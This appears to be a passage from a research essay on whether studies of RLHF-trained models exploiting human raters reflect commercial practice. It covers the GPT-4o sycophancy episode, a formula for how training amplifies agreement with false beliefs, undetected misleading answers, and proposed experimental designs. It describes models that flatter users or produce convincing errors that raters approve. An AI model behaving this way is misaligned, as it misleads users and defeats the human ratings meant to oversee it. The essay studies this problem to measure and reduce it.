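A commercial developer can test a model against known answers, balance raters' approval with other rewards, and withdraw a bad release. These are good reasons to think the main study overstates how much exploitation reaches customers.

OpenAI had all of these safeguards in April 2025. Its other rewards did not prevent sycophancy, and it missed the problem in testing because none of its tests measured sycophancy. Withdrawing the update did work, but users could see the flattery in their own conversations. They are much less likely to notice and complain about a plausible invented source.

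The safeguards therefore work better against visible faults than hidden ones, unless the developer has correct answers to check against. OpenAI says it will add sycophancy tests and may block a release over problems such as hallucination and deception. These changes make a repeat of the same failure less likely.

### Selective publication

Laboratory results may also overstate the effect because researchers and journals prefer striking findings. For example, suppose training raises the false positive rate by 10 percentage points, and many studies the size of the main one measure that rise, each with a margin of error of 13 points. If only studies that found a rise of more than 13 points were published, about a third would be, and their average estimate would be about 17 points.

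Selection of this kind could inflate the main study's figures, but it is unlikely to account for them entirely. If there were no true effect, a rise above 13 points would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time, and the study found a rise that large in all three versions of its experiment. The versions are not fully independent, because they share some questions and methods. A flaw that affected the whole reading task, such as the missing story text, is a more serious concern than chance.

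Companies also choose what to publish. A developer that found its raters approving more and more wrong answers would have commercial reasons not to disclose this, although it might publish the finding to warn others or to show that it had fixed the problem. Without knowing what went unpublished on either side, we can't assume that the public record exaggerates the risk overall.

### More capable models and stronger training

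Current commercial models can draw on much more information and write much better than the small models in the main study. They may be able to invent evidence that a small model could not, and raters are less likely to recognize it as false. If so, the problem is worse in commercial models than in the study.

Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in a model with 27 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to the smallest models. But a more capable model can earn approval more easily by being right.

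Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of when training makes the problem worse. They consider prompts in which the user has a false belief, so that the model can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply scores $g$ points above every correction. If $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores, then

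$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta g}$$

For an agreeing reply that scores half a point higher, this gives:

| Model agrees before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 4$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 29% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% of the time | 2% | 7% | 60% |

If a model can produce the right answer and rarely abandons it, training has little to amplify, as the second row shows. This is the best reply to the argument from capability, though very strong training can amplify even a small initial tendency to abandon right answers.

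The formula also shows that longer commercial training need not make things worse, because more training strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, which may be honesty. If corrections score half a point higher instead, the model that agreed 20% of the time falls to about 3% when $\beta$ is 4. In practice, replies of the same kind get different scores. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make training increase agreement under strong optimization pressure, even if corrections score higher on average.

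Longer training is also not quite the same as a higher $\beta$, because a developer can train for months while limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, and can collect new labels along the way.

### Cases that nobody notices

If a model successfully misleads a rater, the developer's records look the same as they would for a correct answer. This is a reason to suspect that exploitation goes unseen, but it isn't evidence that exploitation is common, because the records would also show no cases if none had occurred.

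Users discover some errors only after rating the response. A traveller whose chatbot falsely confirmed a booking will find out at the airport, weeks after the thumbs-up went into the training data. Other errors may never surface. In 0.048% of conversations, *Who's in Charge?* found signs, such as acting on a false premise, that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The paper treats this figure as a probable lower limit, since people may not realise they were misled or may not return to say so.

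Rare cases are also easy to miss when reading a sample of conversations. The same study classed 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Someone who read 500 conversations at random would have a 68% chance of seeing no such case, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

The absence of known cases should reassure us more if we would have been likely to hear of one. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that contract ratings have made some commercial model's errors much more convincing. Hearing nothing lowers that probability to about 17% if outsiders would have had an 80% chance of learning about it, but only to about 47% if they would have had a 10% chance.

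The chance of discovery is probably high for blatant flattery, as the GPT-4o case suggests, but much lower, probably, for plausible errors that paid raters approved. A user who catches a chatbot in a convincing mistake can't tell from that alone whether the ratings caused it, because the model might have made the same mistake just as convincingly before anyone rated it. An investigator would need the earlier version of the model, the raters' labels and a reliable set of correct answers to show that the ratings were responsible. Developers normally keep the first two private.

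## How could a study come closer to production conditions?

Researchers can copy one developer's conditions as closely as possible, or they can vary the conditions and measure which ones change the result. Economists have argued about a similar choice for two decades, because some people behave differently in a laboratory than in a market.

### Card dealers and their customers

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, describe an experiment List ran with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, experienced dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules didn't require them to. List then sent buyers with similar offers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was studying them. Higher offers made little difference to the quality of the cards there unless buyers could verify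 the quality and might come back.

Levitt and List name five things that can make laboratory results differ from behavior in the field: moral concerns, scrutiny, context, the stakes and who chooses to take part. In one experiment on scrutiny, people divided \$10 with a stranger. Ordinarily 46% gave away at least \$3, but only 16% did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what (later experiments cast doubt on this result).

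The economist Colin Camerer replied that these features matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can change most of them when a particular setting matters. He relied on studies that paired laboratory and field results. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), an essay on the dispute, he found conclusive differences between the two in one closely matched study. In looser comparisons, laboratory and field results agreed in more than 20 cases and differed strongly in two. The essay also reports that he considered the card-dealer result statistically unreliable, though List still cites it. Counting studies gives only a rough guide, since a small study can miss a real difference.

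Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Most experiments aim to find the direction of an effect, and both sides largely accept that the direction carries over. The size is much less likely to carry over. By this reasoning, the main study's finding that training increased the false positive rate would be more likely to hold in production than its estimate of a 24-point increase.

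Being observed probably makes participants in rater studies more careful, so a study may understate how many errors people miss when no researcher is watching. But reviewers and time-tracking software also monitor commercial raters. The bigger difference may be that researchers want accurate verdicts, while team leaders may want more verdicts per hour.

Volunteers may also be unusually conscientious. Some dealers who declined List's laboratory invitation later sold cards to his buyers without knowing they were being studied. These dealers were less generous than those who had accepted, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

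### Why copying one setting is not enough

The direction of a result can reverse when an experiment leaves out something important. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody agrees to pay it. Laboratory experiments found that Dutch auctions raised less money than sealed-bid auctions, but a field experiment found the opposite. Kessler and Vesterlund report that economists first attributed the reversal to general differences between the laboratory and the field. Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica then noticed that the price had fallen by 0.75% to 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, and by about 5% a day in the field. They varied the speed in a laboratory and got both results.

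A faithful copy of the field auction would have reproduced the field result without showing what caused it. Rater studies have the same problem, and outsiders don't know exactly which conditions to copy. A developer's guidelines may also change before the study is published.

A laboratory study can also miss the effect of letting people choose whether to take part. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid, including the losers. When used for charity, these auctions raised more money than other methods in laboratory experiments, where everybody took part, but less in the field, where many potential donors stayed away. A study that requires raters to judge every item could mislead in the same way, because commercial raters can often skip the long and difficult ones.

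Small choices by researchers can also have a surprisingly large effect on results. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, cites a project that randomly assigned thousands of people to different experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. He also cites a review of 86 studies in which differences in design and analysis affected results more than differences between populations did. Neither concerns language models, but both give reason to doubt that recruiting more realistic raters would be enough.

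### A two-by-two experiment

Researchers could collect a model's answers from before and after training and randomly assign raters to one of four conditions. Raters would have either 3 or 15 minutes per answer and would earn a bonus either for being right or for agreeing with another rater. Every condition would use the same answers. Each rater would judge answers from both versions of the model but never see the same question twice.

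The table gives false positive rates before and after training. The figures for 3 minutes and a bonus for being right are rounded from the main study's reading task. The rest are invented.

| Time limit | Bonus for being right | Bonus for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 41% → 65% (+24) | 45% → 73% (+28) |
| 15 minutes | 22% → 32% (+10) | 30% → 52% (+22) |

The quantity of interest is how much the rise differs between conditions. For raters with a bonus for being right, it is

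$$(65 - 41) - (32 - 22) = 24 - 10 = 14 \text{ points}$$

When raters are paid for correctness, the time limit changes the effect of training by 14 points. When they are paid a bonus for agreeing, it changes the effect by only 6 points (28 − 22), possibly because raters can lose money by answering honestly. If the study had varied only the time limit and paid for correctness, a developer that pays for agreement would expect more than twice the benefit it would actually get from longer deadlines.

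Suppose that a real company gives its raters 15 minutes and pays them for agreeing. Researchers who copied only those conditions would find a rise of 22 points, close to the main study's 24. They might conclude that time and pay hardly matter, when the effects of the longer deadline and the worse incentive had nearly cancelled each other out.

For a fair comparison, the two bonuses should pay about the same on average, or the amount of money will differ along with the rule. Raters need practice rounds that show them what they earned, because they can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. In the agreement conditions, researchers should compare each rater with a fixed set of earlier verdicts, so that one participant's choices don't affect another's pay. If many people quit under one condition, the remaining raters may be unusually fast or careless, so researchers should report how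 many left and when.

A third time limit, of about eight minutes, would help too. Training had its largest effect there in the earlier model of detection, and an experiment with limits of only 3 and 15 minutes would miss it.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the main study. With about 100 verdicts behind each percentage, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing the margin to 7 points would take about 670 verdicts per percentage, if the verdicts are independent. Testing with the same precision whether time matters more under one bonus than the other (14 points against 6) would take about 1,400 per percentage. Extra verdicts on the same few answers add less information than verdicts on new ones, so the researchers would need more questions as well as more raters.

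This experiment would show how conditions affect raters' judgments of a finished model. To learn how conditions affect training, researchers would have to collect training labels under each condition, train a separate model on each set of labels, and have the same group of raters judge all the models.

### Four practical options

List divides the gap between a laboratory result and the effect in the field into four parts:

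$$\text{laboratory effect} - \text{field effect} = \Delta_{\text{people}} + \Delta_{\text{environment}} + \Delta_{\text{awareness}} + \Delta_{\text{participation}}$$

The formula's terms cover who the participants are, how artificial the task is, whether people know they are being studied, and which of them agree to take part. Each option below removes some of the differences between laboratory and production conditions in these areas. Repeatedly training an open model also addresses how the model changes in response to its raters, which the formula leaves out.

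| Option | What becomes realistic | What stays artificial | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit experienced commercial raters | Skills and habits | Task, pay rules, knowing about the study | \$24,000 to \$33,000 for generalists |
| Buy labels through a vendor without revealing the purpose | Recruitment, deadlines, checks | A new client's project; the model doesn't adapt | About \$500,000 |
| Run several rounds on an open model | The model's response to new labels | Usually the raters; a simpler reward | About \$330,000 for four conditions |
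| Work inside a developer | Nearly everything | Test items with known answers | Little for extra ratings; much staff time |

**Experienced commercial raters.** The smaller version of the two-by-two experiment needs about 10,700 verdicts, half of them on right answers so that raters can't just reject everything. If raters used all the time allowed, that would take about 1,600 hours. The table's range uses the median hourly pay in the US survey, \$14.60 to \$20.50, with the lower rate rounded to \$15. Doctors at \$180 an hour would cost about \$290,000.

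Experience may not help on an unfamiliar screen. In auctions, whoever most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much, which is called the winner's curse. List describes professional bidders who avoided this only when the experiment used the kind of auction they knew from work. In an unfamiliar format, they overpaid as students did. A rater who has spent two years comparing pairs of replies might likewise lose some of that skill when judging one reply at a time, so researchers should use a screen the raters already know.

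Raters' non-disclosure agreements also limit this option. Researchers can ask raters to judge new answers but shouldn't ask them to reveal a client's prompts or rules. They should also keep participants' names from vendors.

Researchers could buy labels from a vendor by placing a normal order that includes answers whose correctness they already know. The cost would be Lambert's figure for a smaller contract. NVIDIA published the ratings it bought for HelpSteer3-Preference, but researchers would probably have to negotiate the right to publish theirs before ordering. They should also ask for the unfiltered ratings and the time spent on each item. Lambert says some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

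Researchers would lose some control if they hid an experiment in ordinary work. List points out that they can guarantee random assignment in such an experiment, but not that people follow the assigned treatment, stay in the data or keep from influencing one another. A subcontractor might ignore a request that raters spend 15 minutes on each item, and raters might discuss strange questions in a group chat.

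The raters would not have consented to a study. List argues that American research rules permit some experiments without consent, and that organisations already impose untested policies on people without asking them or measuring the effects. His argument is reasonable if researchers only observe a vendor's usual practice, but weaker if they introduce an agreement bonus that costs honest raters money. An ethics board might require researchers to make up any lost pay, and researchers should never give the vendor individual scores that could lead to a suspension. Withholding the hypothesis from the vendor is different from lying about who the client is or how the client will use the data.

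A study could collect judgements and train an open model over several rounds. Most of the money would go on labels. If each round needed 8,500 judgements, about as many as were used to train the main study's reward model for untimed judgements, three rounds under each of the four conditions would need 102,000. At an average of 9 minutes each and \$20 an hour, these would cost about \$306,000. Twelve training runs as large as the repaired run in the re-examination would add about \$21,000, assuming \$3 per GPU-hour. Researchers could halve the total by starting with two conditions.

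Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds, but with a model instead of human raters. Repeating them with human raters, on questions with known answers, would show whether new labels correct persuasive errors or reinforce them. Researchers could publish the labels, code and models if the participants and the model's licence allow it, but they would have to decide whether to release a model that had become better at misleading people. The results would still come from one open model trained with a simple reward.

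A developer could randomly vary the time estimate on part of its existing queue and add answers from before and after training. Large technology companies already run thousands of experiments on their customers, according to List, so the method would be familiar. The ratings might cost little extra, but experts would have to establish the right answers, and staff would have to keep the test items out of the training data.

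Researchers inside AI companies have published unflattering results, as Sharma and colleagues did about Claude 2's reward model and Meta did about its chat characters. An outside researcher would need a written right to publish any result. The company would have time to remove trade secrets and users' private data, but it could not block the findings. Without that right, the public might hear only about the companies whose raters did well.

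Even a perfect experiment inside one company describes only that company at that time. In List's example, a retailer that tests a policy on customers in Atlanta in 2026 still needs more evidence to predict what customers in Phoenix will do in 2030. Another developer could be more confident in applying the result if the experiment had included deadlines and pay rules like that developer's.

### What every study should report

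The shortened stories in the main study show how much one unreported detail can matter. A study of rater exploitation should report at least these conditions:

- **Raters:** how researchers recruited and screened them, what experience they had, and how many left.
- **Time:** the limit or estimate for each item, the time raters actually spent, and what happened if they ran over.
- **Pay and checks:** hourly earnings, the rule for bonuses, the grounds for rejecting work, and agreement between raters before any filtering.
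- **Instructions:** the full text, including how to weigh truth against other qualities, and the training raters received.
- **Screen and sources:** whether raters saw one answer or two, whether they could choose a tie or "unsure", and what they could consult.
- **Tasks:** where the prompts came from, how researchers established the right answers, and the results for each kind of task, so that others can reweight them.
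- **Training:** who supplied the labels and under what conditions, what the policy and the reward model could see, how many rounds there were, and what else contributed to the reward.
- **Verdicts:** false positive rates before and after training, the number of verdicts behind each, and the individual verdicts under anonymous rater codes.

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend checking raters' consistency by showing them some items again in a later session and some in different words, in random order. If a rater approves an answer in one session and rejects it in another, neither judgment is good evidence that the model's answer misled them.
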